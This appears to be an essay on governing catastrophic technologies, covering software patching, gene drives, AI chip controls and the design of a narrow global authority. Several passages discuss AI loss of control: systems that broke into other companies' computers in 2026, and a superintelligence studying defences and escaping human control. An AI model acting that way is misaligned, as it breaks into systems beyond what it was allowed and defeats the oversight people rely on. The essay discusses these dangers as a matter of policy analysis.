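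The repair was far from complete. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) notes that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP. Some operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the maintainers fixed seven more critical flaws four weeks later, one of which came from an incomplete October repair.

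The defenders lacked people. AI tools had brought a flood of bug reports (Barron, 2026, *Welcoming Daniel Scherzer to the Ecosystem Security Team*). But a member of PHP's small security team has to read each report and try to reproduce the problem before the team reaches a verdict (Daubois, 2026, *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports*). EconoTimes reports that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had delayed one of the October repairs for months.

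In the economists' terms, writing a software repair is a best-shot problem, since one good version can protect every server in the world. Any large technology company could pay for it, but each can leave the others to pay, and PHP remains short of money. Each server's owner decides whether to install the repair. A few people protected much of the world without a treaty, but they had months to prepare only because the researchers who told them about the flaws were on their side.

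### Is attack always cheaper?

The philosopher Michael Huemer doubts that defence can work in the long run. In *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he argues that technology keeps making it easier to produce large effects, good or bad, so that eventually one person will be able to destroy everything, and among eight billion people someone will want to. He thinks defence won't prevent this because nobody can foresee every threat and because destroying things costs less than protecting them. He cites the Cold War, when the Soviet Union considered building missile defences and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, warned that the United States would respond by building more missiles, which were cheaper than the means of shooting them down. Huemer considers near-total surveillance as a remedy, and asks his readers to suggest a better one.

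The evidence on cost partly supports him. The Canadian team that rebuilt horsepox spent about $100,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop and distribute a vaccine. But a defence can be worthwhile even if it costs more than the attack, as long as the country can afford it and it costs less than the losses it prevents. McNamara's argument worked because the United States could answer every new defence with more missiles. A lone attacker with one virus couldn't do that, but a state or someone who released several viruses at once might be able to.

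In software, better tools may eventually favour the defenders. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019) that growing investment on both sides can help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers and defenders each have the same independent chance of finding each one. Attackers can use only the flaws that defenders miss. If each side finds 10 per cent, attackers have 9 usable flaws on average. At 50 per cent they have 25, and at 99 per cent about 1. This assumes that defenders repair every flaw they find, but the PHP maintainers left a known bug unfixed for two years. AI that finds flaws faster could therefore help attackers for a long time unless it also speeds up repairs.

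Huemer's point about foresight is harder to answer. Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, warns in *AI #197* (2026) that AI will gain abilities nobody had considered in advance, and cites recent advances against encryption. Yet the American government and several technology companies responded to those advances by urging a faster move to encryption that cryptographers had already designed to resist quantum computers. Some defences work against threats their designers did not have in mind. Clean air would similarly help against almost any airborne virus, though not against one that spread through water or insects.

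Huemer accepts that the same lack of foresight weakens targeted restrictions. A treaty that listed dangerous pathogens or set a threshold for AI training could also miss the technology that turns out to be dangerous. His objection is therefore a reason to prefer global rules to defences only if the rules are broad enough to cover inventions nobody has thought of.

### Defence against an AI out of control

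Buterin matches defences to the ways an AI might take over. Secure computers would make hacking harder, biological defences would limit the harm from an engineered plague, and tools for checking information would make people harder to manipulate. These defences would help against systems like those that broke into other companies in 2026. They might also delay a more capable system long enough for someone to switch it off.

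These defences would offer much less protection against the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares describe. Unlike a virus, which mutates without a plan, it would study every defence and look for a route nobody had blocked. Defenders would also probably rely on AI to monitor their networks and write repairs, and would have to trust those systems not to escape human control too. Kapoor and colleagues would reply that expecting such an all-powerful system is a mistake. Resilience is therefore a good answer to loss of control only if its supporters are right about how AI will develop.

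Another proposal is to make a safe AI the main defence. Scott Alexander wants to preserve "Plan C", in which the most safety-minded companies build a large lead, use it to make their AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Buterin objects that this differs little in practice from a nationalist race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys", which several companies could hold at once. The plan would also leave people in other countries dependent on the judgement of a company they cannot influence. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that he would instead combine publicly available models and widely distributed defences with oversight across borders.

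### Gene drives that fade away

Gene drives are the best-developed example of changing a technology to keep its effects local. An animal normally passes a given copy of a gene to half its young. A gene drive copies itself onto the matching chromosome, so nearly all the young inherit it. It can therefore spread through a wild population even if it harms the animals that carry it. Scientists hope to use drives against the mosquitoes that spread malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year. In 2018 Kyros Kyrou and colleagues used one to wipe out caged mosquito populations within 7 to 11 generations.

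Mosquitoes cross borders, so one country's release could alter a whole continent's wildlife. Charleston Noble and colleagues (2018) found in a mathematical model that even the least effective gene drives then reported would probably invade wild populations after a small release. Esvelt, among the first to propose this kind of drive, later regretted suggesting it for conservation. In 2017 he and Neil Gemmell compared building a standard drive to creating a new, highly invasive species.

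In *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* (2019), Noble, Esvelt and colleagues describe a gene drive designed to stop spreading. They split it into three parts, C, B and A, with the useful change in A. C makes the animal copy B, and B makes it copy A, but nothing makes it copy C. Only half of an animal's young inherit C, so natural selection can remove it. B then stops spreading, and later A does too.

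To illustrate the difference with a simple calculation, suppose one animal with a single copy of each part escapes into a large wild population. Its descendants always mate with wild animals, and each carrier leaves 1.8 surviving young instead of the usual two.

| Generations after the escape | Carriers of an ordinary drive | Carriers of part A of a daisy-chain drive |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 357 | 20 |
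| 20 | 127,000 | 26 |
| 50 | The whole population | 7 |
| 100 | The whole population | Probably none |

In Noble and colleagues' model, releasing a fairly small number of daisy-chain animals could spread the useful change to nearly all of the local population. They argue that this would let communities decide about their own environment. For instance, an island that wanted to get rid of its rats might need consent from its residents and nearest neighbours, but not from every country with rats.

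Other modelling suggests that the change may spread beyond the target population. Sumit Dhole and colleagues (2018), in *Invasion and migration of spatially self-limiting gene drives*, studied two populations that exchange animals. If the change cut carriers' fitness by up to 30 per cent, a simple daisy-chain drive could hardly be confined to the target population, even when only 0.5 per cent of the animals migrated per generation. The table covers a single escape, but steady migration keeps bringing in animals that still have the whole chain. Dhole and colleagues found that another design, which spreads only once it is common, stays local much more reliably but requires a far larger release.

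The chain could also fail if its parts swapped a piece of DNA, because one of them might then begin copying itself, turning the local drive into an ordinary one. Noble and colleagues looked for sequences different enough to make such a swap unlikely, but only long experiments could show how well this works. People may also move the animals. In 1997 New Zealand refused to allow a virus that kills rabbits, but farmers smuggled it in and spread it.

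A local design also gives up some of the benefit. A daisy-chain drive would need repeated releases in every region, so anyone fighting malaria across Africa would want a drive that crosses borders. Using one would still require agreement among many governments.

### Can an AI system's harm stay local?

Developers can limit what an AI system knows. In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the data used to train fairly small models. The models resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens, or word fragments, of such text, and the filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the question. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because the skills for breaking into software are largely the same as those for writing and repairing it.

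Developers can also limit what a system can reach, by keeping it off the internet or requiring a person to approve its actions. Buterin prefers AI that works as a tool over AI that acts for itself. The break-ins of 2026 show how easily these limits can fail.

The closest AI equivalent of a daisy-chain gene drive is Buterin's proposed chip, which stops working without weekly approval. But the drive fades on its own, while the chips stop only if an international body withholds approval at the right moment. AI models also don't weaken as they spread, because each copy is identical, and whoever holds one can try to remove its limits.

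A safer design also does not restrain anyone who chooses not to use it. A laboratory that can build a daisy-chain gene drive can build an ordinary one, and *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that some AI developers already leave out safeguards to preserve their models' quality. CFC makers switched to safer gases partly because they could make money from the new gases. AI companies have the opposite incentive, since customers pay more for a system that can use the internet and act without supervision.

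Governments could change that incentive. Buterin suggests holding the owners of equipment hijacked by an AI liable for the damage, which would push companies everywhere to secure their computers. Big customers could also refuse to buy systems without certain limits. Such pressure might be enough for ordinary cyberattacks, where each additional careful company reduces the harm. But if one unrestricted system could kill everyone, every country able to build one would have to require the safer design. Governments would still need a shared rule, although companies would accept it more readily if they could still sell something useful.

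## Could a global authority be trusted with this power?

If defences and safer designs are not enough, governments might give a global authority power over the most dangerous technologies. It could close a laboratory or stop a company from training an AI system, even if the host country's government objected. It could protect a resident of Lagos from a company in Texas, but it would also be another distant power that she could not vote out. She would want to know whether she had any say in its decisions and whether anyone could stop it if it went wrong.

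### A say for everyone affected

The main democratic argument for a global authority is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. *The All-Affected Principle* (Fung and Gray, 2024) traces it to a maxim of Roman law: "What touches all similarly must be approved by all." The political scientist Robert Dahl gave the principle its modern form in 1970, but he also saw that it might extend voting rights across national borders. A friend in Latin America had told him, half seriously, that people there should vote in American elections because the results affected them so much.

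In *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), the philosopher Robert Goodin argues that it once made sense for people to vote only with their neighbours, because their most frequent and important dealings were with people nearby. He argues that people far away now have the same claim to a vote, because governments and companies can deeply affect them too. Goodin proposes an extra tier of government above the states, in which everyone affected across borders would have a vote. It would handle only what states cannot or will not handle well, and some private matters would be off limits to every tier.

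This supports the distant bystander's complaint, but several critics doubt that being affected is enough to entitle someone to a vote. Fung and Gray describe Laura Valentini, who lived in Britain during the Brexit referendum but could not vote because she was not a citizen. She thinks she deserved a say because she contributed to the country's shared institutions, not because the result affected her. On that view, a Nigerian has a weaker claim to vote on American laws, though Americans should still take her interests into account. Anna Stilz, another contributor to Fung and Gray's book, points out that a vote may not protect a minority. The Navajo can vote in American elections, but they are too few to protect their interests that way.

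*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (Lagerspetz, 2015) suggests a weaker right, the right to be heard. People seriously affected by a decision could demand information, present their case, appeal the decision or ask for it to be reconsidered. Hospitals and universities already give people such rights without letting them all vote.

In *Against Multilateralism* (2019), Sarah Constantin argues that modern trade and technology could not exist if everyone affected by a decision had to take part in it. She prefers laws against particular harms, ways for people to protect themselves or leave, and contracts that reward good behaviour, because these mostly burden harmful actions rather than harmless ones. Her alternatives work well inside a country with courts, but they do less for someone whom a foreign laboratory might kill, since that person cannot escape the danger by moving and may have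 no court to go to.

### Patients and bystanders

Nigeria has more people with sickle-cell disease than any other country, and its government might hope that better AI will find an affordable cure. A ban on training any AI system more capable than today's would protect Nigerians from a dangerous system built abroad, but it could also delay a cure that some of the same people need for their children.

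On a narrow reading of the principle that people affected by a decision should vote on it, only those whose situation the decision changes count as affected, so nobody could say who should vote until after the vote. If the authority imposed the ban, it would change the prospects of patients who would lose a future medicine, while rejecting the ban would leave everyone exposed to a new danger.

Goodin's solution, proposed in 2007, is to give a vote to everyone who could be affected by any of the options. Patients would then count as much as bystanders. But money or time spent on one thing could always have gone to something else, so almost everyone could be affected by almost any decision. Goodin accepted that, in principle, nearly everyone in the world should have a vote on nearly everything. Lagerspetz replies that a principle with that result cannot help to set the boundaries between electorates.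 He also thinks that only harms can create a right to take part. Supporters and opponents of the ban could then argue over whether losing a medicine that doesn't yet exist is a harm.

When a danger could reach every country, it is easier to decide who should vote than how to count the votes, because everyone is at risk. Suppose ten countries must decide whether to ban an AI system that could make new medicines but might also kill everyone in all ten. Eight of the countries have 10 million people each and want the ban. The other two have 100 million each and oppose it, because the medicines would save 2 per cent of their people from an early death. The medicines would help nobody in the eight smaller countries.

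| Voting rule | For the ban | Against the ban | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| One country, one vote | 8 countries | 2 countries | It passes |
| One person, one vote | 80 million people | 200 million people | It fails |
| Weighted by expected deaths, if the AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone | 0.8 million | 2 million | It fails |
| Weighted by expected deaths, if that chance is 1.8 per cent | 1.44 million | 0.4 million | It passes |

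The weighted votes in the table reflect both the benefit and the risk of allowing the AI. If the risk is 1 per cent, allowing it raises each person's chance of survival in the large countries by one percentage point. If the risk is 1.8 per cent, the gain is only 0.2 points. The result of the vote changes when the risk passes about 1.4 per cent, so officials would have to settle how large the risk is, the question that divides the voters, before they could weight the votes. Lagerspetz makes this objection to weighted voting in general and also notes its poor history. Prussia, for example, divided voters into three classes by the taxes they paid, which let the richest 13 to 20 per cent of men dominate its politics.

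Goodin prefers one vote per person, but his argument depends on the elected body having many tasks. Some voters have more at stake in schools and others in roads, and over a wide range of issues these differences roughly cancel out. They may not cancel out in a body with a single task, such as a water board or an authority that deals only with AI. People who fear a powerful world government want its remit to be as narrow as possible, but a narrow remit weakens the case for giving everyone an equal vote.

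Governments could instead require a majority in each of several groups, as the ozone treaty does with developed and developing countries. In the example, the large and small countries would each have a veto. The patients' side would win every deadlock if companies may carry on until the authority stops them, and the bystanders' side would win if companies need permission first.

Goodin (2010) points out in *Global democracy* that countries limited their rulers' arbitrary power and made them accountable long before they gave everyone a vote. A global authority could similarly start by publishing its reasons, hearing people who object and obeying a court, without waiting for a world election.

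### Consent to risk

The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that being affected by a decision does not in itself give anyone a right to take part in it. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines four men who propose to the same woman. Her choice affects all of them, but none of them has a right to help make it. However, people may stop others from violating their rights, and Nozick asks when merely risking harm to someone counts as a violation.

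He finds no obvious level of risk at which endangering people violates their rights. If only certain harm did, somebody could play Russian roulette with a stranger's head, but if every risk did, nobody could drive a car. Requiring consent from everyone at risk would give each of 8 billion people a veto over any technology that might cause a pandemic. Paying victims afterwards works for a dented fence, but nobody can compensate the dead, and living people may spend years in fear of an accident that never happens.

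Nozick accepts that people may sometimes forbid a risky activity to protect themselves, but argues that they may then owe compensation to those they restrict. If a town bars a man with epilepsy from driving, it should make up for the disadvantage, perhaps by paying for taxis, because driving is an ordinary and important part of life. It owes nothing to someone it forbids from playing Russian roulette with other people.

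If training a superintelligence is like Russian roulette, an authority that banned it would owe the companies nothing. The patients, however, have not endangered anyone. Nozick's principle doesn't strictly cover them, but its reasoning suggests that the countries the ban makes safer should help compensate them. Those countries could fund other research into sickle-cell disease, which would make the ban fairer to Nigeria, though it might not produce the same cure.

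### The fear of a world despotism

Immanuel Kant wanted lasting peace between states but opposed a single world state. In *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose their force as a government's territory grows, so a world monarchy would become a "soulless despotism" and eventually collapse into anarchy. He proposed a league of free states that would keep the peace without power to coerce its members. Modern communications make it easier to govern from a distance, but they could also help a despotism last longer than Kant expected.

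Bostrom sees a strong case for global governance but also lists its dangers. A harmful ideology or a special interest could capture a world government, which would be a single point of failure. States now compete and try different policies, so people can see which work better. A captured world government might never allow the experiments that could show a better way. Any world government would also be further from the people it governed, who might see it as less legitimate, and its officials might become slow or stop serving the public interest.

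The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a totalitarian world government could last for a very long time. Totalitarian rule in the Soviet Union and China softened after its founding leaders died, partly because their successors could see freer countries doing better. Leaders of a world government would have no freer countries to compare theirs with. Better surveillance could prevent rebellion, and life-extending medicine could delay the succession. Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that such a government would emerge within a thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He put the chance at 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries does not fall, but at 25 per cent if it falls to one.

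Caplan admits that these figures are guesses, but they show how much his fear depends on independent states disappearing. An agency that inspects AI datacentres would leave all of today's states in place. His argument applies to such an agency only if it is likely to grow into something much larger, or if a few states use it to control the rest.

### Liberty or survival?

Michael Huemer worries that technology will eventually let one person destroy everything. In *The Case for Tyranny*, he presents a numerical case for giving up liberty. He supposes that humanity could last another million years, which would mean about 100 trillion future lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction this century would then mean an expected loss of 100 million lives. When a reader replied that states had been the best tool for destroying whole peoples, Huemer agreed but said this did not solve the problem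 of dangerous individuals. He wants government officials to be watched most of all if everyone has to be watched.

Bostrom describes a possible surveillance system in which everyone would wear a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. Software would flag suspicious activity, and an officer could then look through the cameras and send a drone or the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone on Earth would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Governments could build the system in advance and leave it mostly unused until an emergency, but he concedes that this "turnkey totalitarianism" would be risky even if nobody intended to switch it on. To lower the risk, several independent bodies might have to approve each use, and officials might see only the information they needed.

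Huemer's calculation can also favour liberty. Suppose that universal surveillance cut the chance of extinction by one in a million but raised the chance of permanent tyranny by one in 10,000. If tyranny took away more than 1 per cent of the value of future lives, the surveillance would do more harm than good. The answer depends on two tiny probabilities that nobody knows how to measure, so very large stakes don't settle the question by themselves.

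The economist Robin Hanson raises a similar problem in a 2018 reply to Bostrom, also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He worries that "bad cases make bad law", and thinks it may be very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely ones that call for less. Bostrom says little about the dangers of strong governance because he considers them well known. Hanson thinks that anyone looking for new reasons to want more governance should look just as hard for new dangers in it. In another post, he compares a world government to a person who could one day choose suicide. With many governments, the others can survive if one makes a fatal choice.

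Hanson also doubts that people are as close to Huemer's dilemma as they fear. He had seen no data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that one person acting alone could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. But past figures offer limited reassurance about a pathogen that nobody has yet made. They are a good reason not to build Bostrom's surveillance system today, but a weaker reason to leave laboratories and DNA suppliers unregulated.

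### Is global control of AI unworkable?

Thierer (2023), in *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, calls control of AI by a global regulator "both unwise and unlikely to work". He expects many countries to refuse to give up AI while their adversaries are improving theirs. Even if a ban worked, he thinks it could create new dangers to humanity by preventing inventions that would have reduced existing ones, and could also limit people's freedom and make countries more hostile to one another. In the paper, written for the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, he recommends constant communication between countries, informal rules ("soft law"), and many overlapping bodies like those that govern the internet, while the United States keeps up with its rivals.

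His prediction has been right so far, since neither Washington nor Beijing has accepted a binding limit on AI. But non-binding measures have not prevented much either. AI companies had published safety frameworks before their models broke into strangers' computers in 2026, and the Paris Call lets companies decide when outside testing is appropriate.

Thierer's two complaints, that a global authority would be unworkable and that it could become a world tyranny, also apply to different kinds of authority, because countries could not ignore an authority strong enough to become one. A weak authority could still do serious harm if its members tried to enforce its rules with bombs.

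### Strong enough to stop a war, too divided to rule

In *Bounding Power* (2007), the American political scientist Daniel Deudney argues that government should extend as far as people's capacity for violence. When armies could do little damage beyond a mountain range, people on either side could safely live under separate governments. Once missiles could cross oceans within an hour, separate governments were no longer enough to keep people safe. But he thinks a single ruler over everyone would be just as dangerous, so the shared institutions must divide power to keep any member from dominating the others.

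His main example is the United States between 1787 and the Civil War. The states could not make separate foreign policies, but they kept their own militias, and the federal government had only a small army. The union was meant to prevent war among the states without becoming an empire over them.

The example also shows how such a union can fail. The same divisions of power that restrained the federal government protected slavery in the southern states, and the war that followed killed more than 600,000 people. Dividing power prevents some abuses by the central government, but it can also make it harder to stop member states from abusing their own people. A global authority on Deudney's model would therefore be safer if it dealt only with dangers that cross borders, but it could then do little for people whose own governments mistreat them.

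The power to control AI might be divided between rivals. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes a 2026 proposal from the forecasters who wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario about the dangers of an AI race. Under Plan A, chips in large datacentres would eventually contain software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Neither country could secretly race ahead, and neither would have to trust the other to stop. But either could also switch off chips that a third country needed for its hospitals, unless the agreement limited when they could do so.

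### Watching chips instead of people

In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* (2026), Scott Alexander replies to people who consider Plan A Orwellian. The proposal would require chip factories, their customers and datacentres to register with the government and accept inspections, but it would not require anyone to wear a camera. Alexander compares this to American controls on addictive medicines such as Xanax, which create extra paperwork for factories and pharmacies and annoy doctors and patients, but have not turned the country into a police state.

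He argues that ordinary phones and laptops could stay outside the system because they are poorly suited to training AI. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world, which is more than any government could secretly collect.

Alexander concedes some drawbacks. Chips would become a little more expensive. After 2030, companies could not train new open-weight models, though nobody would search people's computers for old ones. If production of consumer electronics roughly doubled, governments might have to tax the devices or make companies redesign them to prevent AI training. People who run powerful computers at home might reasonably object to hardware that limits what they can do with it.

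Plan A would also make AI companies publish the research behind their models, so that a company elsewhere with enough chips could build similar ones. The goal is to have about ten strong AI companies spread across three to six countries by 2035. But Alexander worries that a government might adopt the ban on open-weight models, which concentrates power, without the publication requirement that would help spread it.

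His reply to the charge of surveillance is convincing as long as dangerous AI needs a large datacentre. If developers keep needing fewer chips to build equally capable AI, inspectors would eventually have to search ordinary offices, and later perhaps homes, to find it. The authority would then have to choose between letting the danger spread and becoming the intrusive body its supporters had promised it wouldn't be.

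To guard against engineered pathogens, an authority could check DNA suppliers and the highest-security laboratories without watching the public. Bostrom recommends similar measures, including background checks for some laboratory workers and better tracking of key materials. But if someone could make a pandemic virus from materials found in any kitchen, checking suppliers and laboratories would not be enough.

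### Safeguards for a narrow authority

The objections to world government are much stronger against a general authority than against a narrow one. Bostrom's argument supports only the narrow kind, because he argues for the power to prevent civilisational devastation, not the power to make states cooperate on everything else.

| | Narrow authority | General world government |
|---|---|---|
| Remit | A fixed list, such as the largest AI training runs and a few pathogens | Anything it considers a global concern |
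| Force | Inspectors, and the power to switch off or seal equipment | Its own police and army |
| Appeal | An independent court can overturn its decisions | Its own courts have the last word |
| Expiry | It closes after ten years unless members renew it | None |
| Exit | Members may leave after long notice and give up the controlled equipment | None |

A powerful state can capture an authority even if its remit is narrow. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons has a single task, but in 2002 the United States persuaded its members to dismiss the director-general, José Bustani, before his term ended. An international tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. States can also use inspections for their own purposes. In 1999 American officials told reporters that their country's intelligence services had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq as cover for eavesdropping. An authority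 would be harder to capture if several countries paid for it, its head could not be dismissed without a hearing, and inspectors from rival countries worked in the same teams.

Appeals matter most to people whom the authority has wrongly accused. In 2001 a committee of the UN Security Council put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people suspected of links to al-Qaeda. Governments froze his assets, though he had not seen the evidence or had a hearing. The European Union's highest court struck down the EU's measures against him in 2008. The next year the Security Council created an ombudsperson to review such cases, and in 2012 the committee took Kadi off the list. If appeals against an AI authority took as long, a company it had closed by mistake might go bankrupt long before winning. The authority could limit the damage by sealing equipment instead of destroying it, and by paying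 compensation when it lost an appeal.

An expiry date would force the authority to show that it was still needed. This would suit AI, since limits on computing power may stop working within a decade. But each renewal would also give powerful members a chance to demand favours in return for their support. If members failed to agree, the controls would end on the expiry date even if the danger remained. Members could reduce that risk by voting several years before the deadline.

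The right to leave is the hardest safeguard to design. It protects members against an authority that abuses its power, but when one careless country could release a danger on everyone, it also lets any member endanger the rest, as North Korea did when it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a bomb. A country could be allowed to leave only after inspectors had removed or sealed the equipment that made its membership necessary, although its scientists and engineers would still have their knowledge.

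None of these rules would stop a determined group of great powers from ignoring the court or refusing to close the authority on time. The strongest protection is that the authority would have no army and its members would keep theirs, but this is also its greatest weakness, because it could not force a nuclear power to comply.

### When the danger is extinction, or nobody agrees how likely it is

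If an AI project could cause extinction, an authority that wrongly allows it may not get another chance, whereas a project that was wrongly stopped can restart. This is a reason to let the authority stop projects at once and hear appeals afterwards, and it makes letting members leave at will very hard to defend. But a tyranny might also be impossible to reverse, and patients who die waiting for a cure won't benefit when research restarts.

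The choice between a narrow authority and a general world government depends on how likely extinction would be without either. Suppose that a narrow authority would halve the risk of extinction but have a 1 per cent chance of becoming a lasting tyranny, while a general world government would remove 80 per cent of the risk but have a 10 per cent chance of becoming one. Suppose too that a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as extinction. The narrow authority would then be worth having if the risk of extinction were above 1 per cent, and the general government would be better than the narrow one only if the risk were above 15 per cent.

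The numbers are invented, but any plausible ones would give a similar pattern, as long as the general government is more effective and more dangerous than the narrow authority. Someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should want neither, while someone who puts it at 5 per cent should want the narrow authority. Someone as sure of disaster as Eliezer Yudkowsky could rationally accept the general government if a treaty like his would not be enough. Much of the disagreement about world government therefore comes from different estimates of how dangerous the technology is.

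An authority has to act even though its members disagree about the risk. They could agree in advance which powers to give it and on what evidence, so that the most optimistic or most pessimistic member doesn't control each decision. They might begin by letting it keep a register of AI chips and carry out regular inspections, which would require little of sceptics, and add the power to halt training only if outside testers found that a model could escape its developers' control.

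Building controls before the danger is clear risks turnkey totalitarianism, but the risk is much smaller for a register of chips than for cameras in people's homes. If the danger turned out to be imaginary, a later government could still use the cameras to watch everyone, whereas the register would only show it where the chips were.
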